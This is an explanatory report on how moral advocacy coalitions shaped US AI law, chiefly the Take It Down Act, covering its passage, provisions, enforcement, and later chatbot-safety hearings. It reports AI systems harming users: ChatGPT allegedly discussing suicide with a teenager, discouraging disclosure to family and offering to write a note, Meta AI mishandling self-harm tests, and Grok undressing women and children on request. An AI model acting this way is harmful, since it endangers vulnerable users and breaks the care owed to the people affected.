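# Child-safety, religious, anti-pornography and privacy groups in the making of AI law

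## The groups, the laws and the questions in dispute

The Take It Down Act is a United States federal law against non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of a real person, genuine or made with AI, published without that person's consent. President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the Act makes such publication a crime in certain circumstances. It also requires online platforms to remove a picture within 48 hours after the person shown in it complains.

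The Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations* has 102 names. They include the lobbying arm of Concerned Women for America, a conservative Christian organisation; National Religious Broadcasters, an association of mostly evangelical radio and television ministries; and Porn Free Colorado. TikTok, Meta, Microsoft, the dating app Bumble and Match Group, which owns Tinder, are also on the list.

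Many of the campaigning groups on the list are decades older than the current wave of AI and took up AI policy through their existing causes. They are now among the most effective lobbies on it. They helped pass the Take It Down Act and have pressed for online safety laws that now cover chatbots. In 2025 they also helped defeat the moratorium, a proposal to bar US states from enforcing their AI laws for up to ten years. Mixed coalitions, in which groups that disagree on most other things ally on one measure, have won most of these fights.

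### The kinds of group

A moral advocacy group is an organisation whose main cause is a moral one that is older and broader than AI. Child-safety groups are the best known. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) opened in 1984 to help find missing children, and later became the place where internet companies report child sexual abuse material. Common Sense Media began in 2003 by rating films and games for parents. Such groups treat AI as a new form of a familiar threat. In a statement of support that Senator Capito's office (2024) published, NCMEC's president, Michelle DeLaune, described deepfakes, realistic but false images of real people made with AI, as the latest of the "emerging threats to child safety online".

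The anti-pornography groups have a longer history of disappointment. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) was founded in 1962 as Morality in Media and for much of its existence pressed prosecutors to enforce obscenity laws. It now bases its arguments mainly on exploitation and lack of consent, which has won it allies that an obscenity campaign would not have attracted. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* recounts that the group's staff attended the White House signing of the Take It Down Act by personal invitation.

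Religious and family-policy groups have the widest agenda. Evangelical broadcasters founded National Religious Broadcasters in 1944 to protect their access to the airwaves. Concerned Women for America formed in 1979 to oppose the Equal Rights Amendment, and the Family Policy Alliance works on abortion, schooling and marriage in state capitals. These groups' interest in technology grew out of their concern for parents' authority over what reaches their children.

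Civil-liberties groups defend free speech and privacy against state and corporate power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, founded in 1990, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, founded in 1994, fought early battles over government wiretapping and censorship of the internet. Privacy is also a moral cause in its own right, and the groups devoted to it are divided over the bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center is on the committee's list of the bill's supporters. The Center for Democracy & Technology was among 12 organisations that wrote to the Senate in February 2025 warning that the bill could suppress lawful speech.

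Frontier safety groups did not come to AI from an earlier cause. They are mainly concerned with severe harm, including loss of human control, from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The Center for AI Safety is a clear example. In 2023 it gathered signatures from leading researchers for a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Two organisations on the committee's list nearly fit this type. Encode Justice, now Encode, began in 2020 with a campaign against the use of algorithms in California's bail system, and later co-sponsored a state bill on frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, lobbies on a similar range of AI issues, and in 2024 it helped lead a letter from more than two dozen organisations urging the House to pass the Take It Down Act.

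### How a bill moves, and who enforces it

Most bills in Congress never get past committee. After a member introduces a bill, the House or Senate refers it to a standing committee, a panel of members who specialise in the subject. The committee edits the text in a session called a markup and then votes on whether to send it to the full chamber, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes. The chair decides much of what the committee takes up, so a new chair can revive a bill or block it.

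In the House, majority leaders control the schedule, and most bills that reach the floor go through "suspension of the rules". According to the Congressional Research Service, that procedure allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, but requires a two-thirds vote. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. Ending it against resistance usually takes three-fifths of senators and can use up several days. To avoid this, the Senate often proceeds by unanimous consent, under which a bill comes up at once unless a senator objects.

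These rules favor bills with broad support. A bill that no senator wants to be seen blocking can pass in minutes, while one with 55 supporters and determined opponents may never get a vote. A mixed coalition helps chiefly by making it awkward to object. A conservative senator who dislikes regulation hears from religious broadcasters, a progressive one hears from the National Organization for Women, and one close to the technology industry learns that the industry has no complaint. The Take It Down Act passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 to 2.

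Sponsors short of floor time can try to attach a proposal to an unrelated "must-pass" bill, such as one of the annual measures that fund the government. This is quick, but the proposal can fail because of a dispute over the larger bill. Chow (2025) reports in *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* that lawmakers put the Take It Down Act into a bipartisan spending deal in December 2024, but the deal collapsed after Elon Musk and Trump urged members to reject it. The moratorium's sponsors tried a similar route with a budget bill the following year.

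Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and Congress can choose how much room a statute leaves the states. It may set a floor, which allows states to add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without any federal standard to replace them. That was a serious matter for moral advocacy groups because much American law on children and the internet comes from state legislatures.

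Congress gave enforcement of the notice-and-removal part of the Take It Down Act to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, and a platform that fails to comply faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Letting victims sue platforms instead would have meant reopening Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from civil liability for what their users post. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told Chow that the choice of the FTC was a main reason technology companies accepted the bill. Some Democrats warned that the Trump administration had weakened the agency too much for it to keep up with removal requests.

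### How an issue reaches lawmakers

Lawmakers can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so groups compete over what counts as a problem before they compete over what to do about it. Political scientists and media scholars call the first contest agenda-setting. In it, groups compete for salience, meaning how much the public and lawmakers notice and care about an issue at a given time.

Agenda-setting research began with newspapers and television. In the first study, which McCombs describes in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, researchers asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues of the day during the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking closely matched the prominence of the issues in the previous month's news. Hundreds of studies have followed, and most of their comparisons have found a correlation of 0.5 or more between how prominent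 issues are in the news and how important the public later thinks they are. Correlation alone cannot show whether the news influences the public or the reverse, but experiments by Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder support McCombs's view that the news influences the public. When they showed people heavy coverage of an issue, such as unemployment or arms control, those people gave it more weight in rating the president.

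McCombs adds a second level of influence, in which news coverage affects which features of a subject come to mind as well as which subjects people think about. He suggests that influence over the features may be "the epitome of political power". AI could become the public's top concern while most people pictured a faked nude of a schoolgirl, and that attention might do nothing for someone worried about losing control of AI. Saturation reporting of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal did not change how most Americans judged the president's performance, because they did not think the scandal was relevant to it. McCombs finds the strongest effects among people who see a topic as relevant to them and feel uncertain about it.

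*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews a 2024 study by Schiff of attention to AI on social media and in Congress. Schiff found that public attention led lawmakers' attention when people were discussing the economic side of AI, but found no such influence when they discussed its ethics, even though lawmakers were talking about ethics more and more. If that pattern is general, moral concern about AI needs organised groups to bring it to Congress, and moral advocacy groups were organised long before AI arrived.

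The standard account of timing is John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). It describes three streams that run through government more or less independently: problems people want solved, proposals worked out by specialists, and politics, including elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally the three meet, opening what Kingdon called a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. Advocates who use the window well, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, usually have a proposal ready before it opens.

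The Take It Down Act fits Kingdon's framework closely. The problem was the experience of two teenagers whose classmates had made fake nudes of them, and Senator Ted Cruz's office drafted the proposal. The politics changed when Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee in January 2025 and Melania Trump took up the cause. But it is easy to fit a case to the framework afterwards, and critics complain that the framework is too flexible to test. Later scholars, whose work Signé surveys, have tried to make it more rigorous. Thomas Birkland found that a shocking event does not open a window by itself, and that much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Nicole Herweg and colleagues distinguished the window in which an idea gets onto the agenda from the later one in which it becomes law. The Act's failure in December 2024 shows the gap between them.

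Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described venue shopping, in which advocates who lose in one forum take the issue to a friendlier one. American technology campaigners do this regularly, moving between Congress, state legislatures and the courts. Federal preemption of state AI laws would close off the state legislatures, the busiest of these venues.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Agenda-setting research explains how a cause gains attention, but is less useful for explaining why a company would choose to be regulated. The usual reference on that question is *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a short 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the FTC. Yandle writes that he had believed costly regulations came from regulators who did not understand economics. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed rules, and he found that many regulators understood economics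 quite well. More surprisingly, people from the regulated industries were sometimes afraid that he would succeed in getting the costly rules scrapped.

So he changed his assumptions. Regulators, he reasoned, try to limit their mistakes, the expense of enforcement and friction with legislators, so they favor simple, uniform rules. Businesses want protection from competition, and a well-made rule can provide it while the public sees only a measure for the common good. His example was the law that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for it on principle. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, supported it because it shut down their legal competitors one day a week. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers needed the Baptists because their financial interest alone might never have won the ban.

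Yandle expected laws of this kind to last, since a repeal has to overcome both groups at once. The moral argument also has to suit the government of the day. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a reassessment by another regulatory economist, found that the kind of moral argument that succeeds varies dramatically between administrations.

Meta and TikTok only loosely resemble Yandle's bootleggers, because the Take It Down Act puts duties on the companies that endorsed it, whereas Sunday closing put no burden on the bootleggers. A large platform can probably meet a 48-hour deadline more cheaply than a small rival, which would be the sort of advantage Yandle had in mind, though that alone doesn't show why Meta signed. Gandhi argues more modestly that the companies agreed because the bill left alone the protection they cared about most. Letters sent to House leaders in April 2025, quoted in the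 Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* release, suggest that supporters understood the same text differently. NCMEC and its co-signers, more than 185 organisations, wrote that it would "hold technology companies accountable". Meta, Amazon, X, Google and several trade groups wrote separately that it would "better equip tech companies to take action". Companies have helped draft other child-safety bills, which gives more grounds for Yandle's suspicion in those cases.

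### The questions and the four positions

This history raises the questions of which AI risks mixed coalitions bring to lawmakers' attention and what frontier safety groups should learn from these coalitions.

People who work on these laws hold four broad positions. Moral advocates see AI as the newest means of committing old wrongs against children, families and human dignity, and want companies to face enforceable duties now to prevent them. Civil-liberties groups reply that hurried removal deadlines and age assurance (any method a service uses to check or estimate whether a user is an adult) lead to censorship of lawful speech and reduce everyone's privacy. Some safety advocates want frontier safety groups to join coalitions with moral advocacy groups, which have the members, public trust and access to legislators that a young movement lacks. Others think joining would achieve little,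 since the resulting laws seldom address the most severe risks and the allies may leave once they get what they want.

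## How the Take It Down Act became law

In October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned that another student had used software to turn ordinary photographs of her and several other girls into nudes, then posted them on Snapchat from an anonymous account. That month Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, learned that classmates had done much the same to her. Both girls tried to get the pictures removed and the students responsible punished. Chow reports that the platforms and school boards responded with silence or indifference.

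In Aledo, the school district could not step in because the student had acted off school grounds. Texas law covered deepfake videos but not doctored photographs, and the girls' parents could not persuade the sheriff's office to take up the case. Three of the victims moved to another school district.

Berry's mother, Anna, then contacted the office of Senator Ted Cruz, which drafted the bill. Cruz himself phoned Snapchat. Chow links the call to Mani's pictures, while other accounts link it to the Texas girls' pictures and say Snapchat removed them within an hour, months after the family first asked. Cruz complained that it should not take "a sitting senator getting on the phone", and that the company would have acted at once for Taylor Swift, sexual deepfakes of whom had recently spread online.

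### Two bills on the same harm

Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. At the time, the DEFIANCE Act looked more likely to pass. That bill, led by the Democrats Dick Durbin in the Senate and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in the House, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. It passed the Senate in July 2024.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had already given victims a federal right to sue over real intimate pictures in 2022, but it is unsettled whether that law covers AI-made ones. DEFIANCE would settle that question. It would be less useful to a teenager who does not know who made a picture, cannot afford a lawyer, or mainly wants the picture gone. Cruz's bill offered such a person a removal deadline and the threat of prosecution, neither of which federal law then provided.

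Cruz's bill probably overtook DEFIANCE because of who held power, not because the bills differed in content. From January 2025 Durbin and Ocasio-Cortez were in the minority in their chambers, while Cruz chaired the committee that handled his own bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told Chow that Cruz had "put an unbelievable amount of muscle" into it. Gandhi also said technology companies supported the bill because it left Section 230 alone, but DEFIANCE is aimed at perpetrators and does not open platforms to lawsuits either.

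Many advocates had wanted both Take It Down and DEFIANCE. MacKenzie's *Coalition Pushes Congress to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes* describes a December 2024 letter, which ARI helped to lead, asking House leaders for the two bills together. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called them "easy, bipartisan solutions". The following spring, 13 groups, including ARI, Encode, Common Sense Media and the National Organization for Women, wrote in support of Take It Down alone before a House hearing, according to MacKenzie's *Advocacy Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes*. They could not ask for DEFIANCE too because Ocasio-Cortez did not reintroduce it until May 2025. The Senate passed it again in January 2026.

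### One failure and one success

The Commerce Committee approved Cruz's bill unanimously in the summer of 2024. In September he asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Cory Booker, a Democrat from Mani's home state, objected. *Fake Images and Real Victims*, the reporter Peter Beck's review of the first prosecutions, describes Booker's worries about vague language and excessive criminal penalties. The two senators spent about two months on amendments, including one that specified which kinds of website the removal duty would cover. Booker then became a co-sponsor, and the bill passed the Senate in December.

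By then it was too late in the session for the House to consider the bill at its normal pace, so it went into the spending deal that Musk and Trump helped defeat. Congress instead passed a smaller package without the bill. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so Cruz had to reintroduce it in January 2025.

The second attempt went quickly, largely because the senators had already settled their disagreements. Cruz reintroduced the bill on 16 January 2025, and the Senate passed it on 13 February. Getting it through the House was harder, and a spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that the biggest obstacle for such bills is getting priority and floor time. In March Melania Trump held an event in Washington with Berry, Mani and other victims, her first solo public appearance since returning as First Lady. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill in early April, and the majority leader,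 Steve Scalise, promised a vote. The House passed it by 409 to 2 on 28 April. Trump signed it on 19 May and invited his wife to add her signature.

James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, welcomed the law that day in the group's *Statement on the Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), but most of his statement was about what Congress had not done. He called the act the only AI safety law Congress had passed and attacked the moratorium, which House Republicans were then advancing in their budget bill.

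### What the Act forbids and requires

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created a set of crimes, which took effect immediately, and a removal duty for platforms, which took effect a year later.

The crimes concern "intimate visual depictions" of an identifiable person, meaning someone whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, appears with the picture. A "digital forgery" is such a depiction that was made or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell from a real one. The definition therefore covers convincing edits made in ordinary photo-editing programs but not obvious cartoons.

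What prosecutors must prove depends on the age of the person shown. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published the picture online and that the publication was meant to cause, or did cause, psychological, financial or reputational harm. The picture must not concern a matter of public interest or show something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. For a forgery, prosecutors must also prove that the person did not consent to publication. For a real picture, they must prove that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person reasonably expected privacy. If the person is under 18, consent and public concern are not part of the test. Prosecutors need only prove that the defendant knowingly published the picture intending to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to sexually arouse anyone.

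Threatening to publish is also a crime when the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress. The maximum prison terms, which a court can combine with a fine, are these:

| Picture | Publishing it | Threatening to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Real, of an adult | 2 years | 2 years |
| Real, of a minor | 3 years | 3 years |
| Digital forgery of an adult | 2 years | 18 months |
| Digital forgery of a minor | 3 years | 30 months |

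A court must also order anyone convicted of publishing such images to pay restitution and forfeit the material and any proceeds. The Act exempts good-faith disclosures to the police and disclosures for legitimate medical, scientific or educational purposes. It also does not cover images that already count as child pornography under older laws with heavier penalties. Consenting to a picture being made does not count as consenting to its publication. This rule addresses the common case of a former partner who says the pictures were taken willingly.

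The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what their users post, and to any site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate imagery. It exempts broadband providers, email, and services that mostly offer content they have chosen themselves, such as a film-streaming site with a comments page. There is no similar exemption for private messaging services, which is one of the civil-liberties groups' objections.

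A victim, or someone acting for them, starts the process by sending the platform a signed request that identifies the picture, gives contact details and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable if the picture turns out to be lawful. The FTC can treat failure to comply as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, including by non-profit bodies that are usually outside its authority.

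The Congressional Research Service found a gap in the drafting. The criminal part names intimate visual depictions and digital forgeries separately, but the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. A court could conclude that Congress meant two different things and that platforms need not remove deepfakes, the pictures that prompted the bill. But the Service also notes that the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the broader term should include it. Other open questions are whether sending a picture to one person counts as publishing it, and whether a platform could use Section 230 as a defence against the FTC.

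### Who signed and who stayed out

The coalition existed well before the bill's second attempt. In the Senate Commerce Committee's summer 2024 release *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Cruz's staff claimed the support of more than 60 organisations. RAINN, the country's largest organisation against sexual violence, had led a joint letter, and the Fraternal Order of Police and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had written their own. Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, Bumble, Match Group and IBM had endorsed the bill. About three times as many organisations backed NCMEC's letter to House leaders in April 2025.

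The Senate Commerce Committee issued more than one version of its list of supporters. The 90 names on one version fall roughly into the groups below, though a few would fit in more than one row.

| Kind of supporter | Names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Groups against sexual violence, child abuse and trafficking | 23 | RAINN, Hope for Justice, Street Grace |
| Technology, games and general business | 14 | Meta, Google, Roblox, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
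| Religious, family-policy and conservative groups | 11 | Family Policy Alliance, The Danbury Institute, Heritage Action |
| Child-safety and parents' groups | 7 | NCMEC, ChildFund |
| Sport and entertainment | 7 | Major League Baseball, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA |
| Anti-pornography and decency groups | 6 | NCOSE, Citizens for Decency, Enough is Enough |
| Liberal, women's and consumer groups | 4 | National Organization for Women, Public Citizen |
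| Police | 4 | Fraternal Order of Police |
| AI policy groups | 2 | Encode Justice, ARI |
| Others | 12 | American Psychological Association, National Association of Counties |

Child-safety, anti-pornography and religious or conservative groups account for 24 names, about a quarter of the list, and groups that fight sexual violence, child abuse and trafficking account for 23. That balance helped the campaign. Opposing publication without consent did not divide these supporters, but opposing pornography in general would have, because several of them do not object to it between consenting adults.

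The companies' statements suggest what they hoped to gain. TikTok wrote that it wanted "a uniform federal standard", which is easier to follow than dozens of state laws. IBM, which sells AI systems and runs no social network, praised the liability the bill would place on people who distribute such images. Internet Works, a coalition of internet companies, thanked committee staff for working with it and said an amendment would help small and medium-sized firms comply. Its support somewhat weakens the suspicion that large platforms backed the bill to burden smaller rivals, since the coalition had considered the effect on smaller firms.

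The pornography industry did not support the bill. Its trade body, the Free Speech Coalition, later explained the rules to its members in a compliance notice, *Reminder*. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the 90-name list of supporters, and neither are the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union or the Center for Democracy & Technology. Open opposition came mostly from civil-liberties groups like these three, along with some technology-industry advocates, who objected to censorship and threats to encryption. One of the sharper legal critiques, *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the technology industry's support "shortsighted" because the removal duty endangers any service that hosts other people's content.

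### Heritage's blueprint, tested against 2024

Two weeks after the signing, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank whose lobbying arm had backed the bill, published an explanation of why it passed. In *The Blueprint to Passing AI and Social Media Regulations*, Tutor (2025) notes that only 3% of the bills introduced in the previous Congress became law, and credits this one's passage to leadership in both chambers, support from the White House and the endorsement of big technology companies. She considers the companies perhaps the hardest to win over. She traces all three factors to years of pressure, including 24 congressional hearings on children's online safety since 2019 and a run of state laws. She recommends the same strategy for passing targeted rules on AI chatbots and social media.

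The bill failed in December 2024 with the same text and many of the same supporters as when it later became law, so comparing the two attempts is a useful way to test what changed the outcome. Support in the two chambers does not seem to have made the difference, because the Senate had passed the bill without dissent and House leaders had accepted it into the spending deal.

Most of the industry support was also in place by December. Chow describes Cruz's office persuading Meta and Snapchat after he became chair, but the committee's release from the previous summer already includes Meta's endorsement. Later supporters, including Amazon, Google and X, which signed the April 2025 letter, made opposition even less likely, but companies had not stopped the bill in December. Nearly all the hearings had taken place by then too, and they had not been enough to get the Kids Online Safety Act, a broader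 bill on platforms' duties to minors, through the House in the same Congress.

The evidence best supports Tutor's account of the White House's role. In December 2024 the president-elect helped sink the package that contained the bill, but by March 2025 his wife was campaigning for the bill. Her endorsement cannot explain the Senate vote, which came first. But the House committee acted about a month after her event, and Cruz's spokesperson told Chow that the House moved quickly because of her. Cruz's office had reason to flatter the First Lady, though the sequence of events fits the claim.

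Tutor leaves out two other changes. Cruz had become a committee chair, and the bill moved on its own early in a two-year Congress instead of as part of a spending package in the last days of one. Broad support removed objections but could not by itself get a bill onto the House calendar. DEFIANCE passed the Senate in July 2024, five months before Take It Down first did, and still died in the House. A coalition that copied the blueprint without a powerful sponsor who controlled time in Congress could well see its bill die there too.

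### Enforcement since

The criminal provisions took effect the day Trump signed the act, and the first conviction came within a year, when James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. Between December 2024 and June 2025, he had harassed at least six women with real and AI-made sexual images, sending some to their mothers and co-workers. He had also made sexual images of boys from his community. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone.

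In September a court sentenced him to 15 years, as 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. Most of that sentence cannot come from the new law, which sets a maximum of two years for publishing a forgery of an adult. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, which were already federal crimes. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to apply the Act's definition of a forgery. Beck writes that one of the women could tell the pictures were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched. A defendant who went to trial might argue that a reasonable person would have noticed too.

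In May 2026 prosecutors in New York charged two more men, Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that they posted deepfakes of about 140 women between them, including actresses, singers and politicians, and that viewers opened Shannon's albums millions of times. Each faces up to two years in prison if convicted. In June federal agents seized two domains that had hosted hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women, the first website seizure under the Act. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* credits Italian police with the original tip and reports that a parallel French investigation led to an arrest in Nice.

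These cases have little in common with Berry's, which started the campaign. The closest is that of Hernandez, who allegedly used graduation pictures from a high-school yearbook. Beck concludes that the Act has given prosecutors a useful tool against prolific offenders, but that it is unclear how well it will work against a single ex-boyfriend or classmate. When the culprits are schoolchildren, the consequences may be lighter and come from outside the Act. Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) mentions two teenage boys who received probation in March. For girls targeted by schoolmates, the removal duty probably matters more than the criminal law.

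The week before that duty took effect in May 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Apple, Discord, Reddit and Snapchat, to remind them of the deadline. According to the FTC (2026), the agency also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid requests or have no way of receiving them. According to another FTC release (2026), a day after the deadline it sent warning letters to 12 sites offering "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a nude. The FTC accused the sites of lacking a removal process. It did not object to the tools themselves, because the Act does not ban offering them. The letters also show that the FTC takes the removal duty to cover AI-made pictures, though a court may later disagree.

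By the autumn, no FTC lawsuit against a platform was publicly known. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a consumer notice from late September, explains how to complain about a platform that has missed the 48-hour limit. It is not yet clear whether the Democrats who doubted that a weakened agency could keep up were right. Letters may have been enough to make the large platforms comply, but complaints alone will not show how many requests platforms refuse or ignore.

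### Why this harm was easy to legislate on

Few AI harms have a victim who can testify at a Senate hearing. Berry and Mani testified before Cruz at a field hearing in Texas, spent hours with congressional offices and reporters, and stood beside the First Lady. The law also depends on such a person, because without an identifiable individual there is no offence and nobody is entitled to request removal. Lawmakers have no comparable victim to hear from when a harm is spread thinly over millions of people or has not happened yet.

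Congress also did not have to decide whether the conduct was wrong, because states had spent 12 years passing laws against what people once called revenge porn. Beck notes that nearly every state had enacted at least one law on deepfakes. The drafters could cover forgeries along with real pictures and set the same maximum penalty for publishing either. AI had made an old offence easier to commit, and possible against anyone with a photograph online.

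Complying with the Act was cheap compared with other technology regulation. A platform has to delete a file it has been told about, and some of the tools for doing so already existed. Meta's endorsement mentions StopNCII.org, which helps people stop intimate pictures of them from spreading, and NCMEC's older Take It Down service, which covers pictures taken when the person was a child. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* distinguishes that voluntary service from the Act, which compels platforms to respond to victims anywhere in the world. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, limited the search for copies to known identical ones, and protected platforms from claims over mistaken removals. The burden may fall more on people whose lawful posts are removed, but they were not part of the coalition.

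The bill also placed no duty on companies that build AI models. A company may still release a model that produces a convincing nude from a school photograph, because the bill makes it a crime to publish the image and requires the platform hosting it to remove it.

In early 2026, users of X began publicly asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. The Take It Down Act could be used against users who published what it defines as intimate pictures, but platforms' duty to remove them was still months from taking effect. Many of the images showed their subjects in bathing suits and probably fall outside the law altogether, because its definition requires nudity or sexual conduct. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act for the second time that January, but it too targets the people who make and share the images. X later put the blame on users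 as well and sued a Grok user whom police had arrested over the exploitation of minors.

Minnesota banned nudification technology in 2026, under a bill that legislators had introduced in 2025, before the Grok scandal. In July xAI sued to block the law. Mike Masnick, who writes on technology law at Techdirt and has little sympathy for Musk, thinks the company has a strong free-speech case. He argues that the ban covers images made with the subject's consent and that its definition of intimate parts extends to the inner thigh. In September a judge ruled against xAI, reasoning that a company facing irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. Masnick criticised the ruling for sidestepping the constitutional question. Musk's company X had signed the April 2025 letter urging the House to pass the Take It Down Act, but xAI challenged the Minnesota law, which put the burden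 on the maker of the software.

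## The moral advocates' case: children, family and human dignity

The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish intimate images without consent and makes platforms remove them. Chatbots pose a different problem for moral advocacy groups, because the harmful words come from a company's own product. Some groups want chatbots regulated because products children use should be safe, some because they think chatbots exploit people and weaken families, and others because they believe God made human beings in his image. The groups often sign the same letters, but their reasons lead to different laws.

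### Parents before the Senate

On 16 September 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, heard from three parents. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, calls the session lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety. One parent testified as Jane Doe. *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, from The Public's Radio, reports that another, Megan Garcia, had lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell, and had sued an AI company.

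The third, Matthew Raine, had lost his 16-year-old son Adam to suicide that April. In his written testimony for *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) recalled that he and his wife searched Adam's phone expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media. They found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which they had thought of as a study tool. It had started as a "homework helper", Raine wrote, and turned into "a confidant, then a suicide coach". By his count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. It discouraged Adam from letting his family find out what he was planning. It gave him hotline details but continued the conversation, and it offered to write a suicide note.

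Raine blamed OpenAI's decisions as well as Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. He cited reports that the company had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into a week to beat a Google release. On the day Adam died, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a talk recommending that companies release AI systems and learn from feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". "Low stakes for who?" Raine asked. He wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o immediately. In *Questions for the Record*, his answers to Senator Booker's follow-up questions, Raine (2025) added that safety and mental health should determine the standards for teenagers' chatbots, "not maximizing profit or engagement". The family is suing OpenAI, so this is one party's account.

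Common Sense Media's witness argued from consumer protection. Torney (2025) wrote in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* that toymakers can't sell to children without safety tests and drug companies can't market untested medicines to them, yet chatbots discuss mental health with teenagers without clinical oversight. His organisation and a Stanford Medicine laboratory had tested leading chatbots through accounts that posed as teenagers'. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations in which testers wrote plainly about suicide or self-harm. When one tester described a month of extreme dieting and asked for weight-loss influencers to follow, Meta AI suggested ten. Torney also wrote that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, because its history pushes the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. If so, children who use chatbots heavily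 are less protected than other children who use them.

Tests like these show how a product can fail when someone looks for failures, but not how often teenagers encounter those failures. But The Washington Post reviewed the work on Meta AI and corroborated many of the results, which makes it hard to dismiss them as staged by a pressure group.

Torney made four requests:

- age assurance, and limits on under-18s' access to companion features;
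- liability for platforms whose AI harms children;
- compulsory safety testing, with open reporting of failures;
- no federal interference with states that write their own rules.

The first would apply to the most widely used AI products as well as to apps sold as virtual friends, because Torney counts ChatGPT as a companion when someone uses it for emotional support. The limits he wants also extend to conversations about mental health.

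### Exploitation, consent and the family

NCOSE describes the same deaths in the language of sexual abuse. In its late 2025 appeal *The Threat to Erase State AI & Online Safety Laws*, the group told supporters that chatbots were "grooming children to die by suicide". Grooming usually means that an adult gradually wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child. Using the word for a chatbot puts the company in the abuser's place, since the company designs the attachment and profits from it.

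This argument concerns exploitation, which is a broader wrong than lack of consent. On a consent-based account, publishing a sexual picture of an adult is wrong if the adult did not agree. Exploiting people means profiting from their weakness, and they may well have agreed because they were poor, frightened, addicted or lonely, so their agreement does very little to excuse it. Exploitation also fits chatbots better. A teenager who spends every evening with an affectionate chatbot does so willingly, and no other person is in the conversation whose consent could be missing, but an advocate can still object that a company is making money from the teenager's loneliness.

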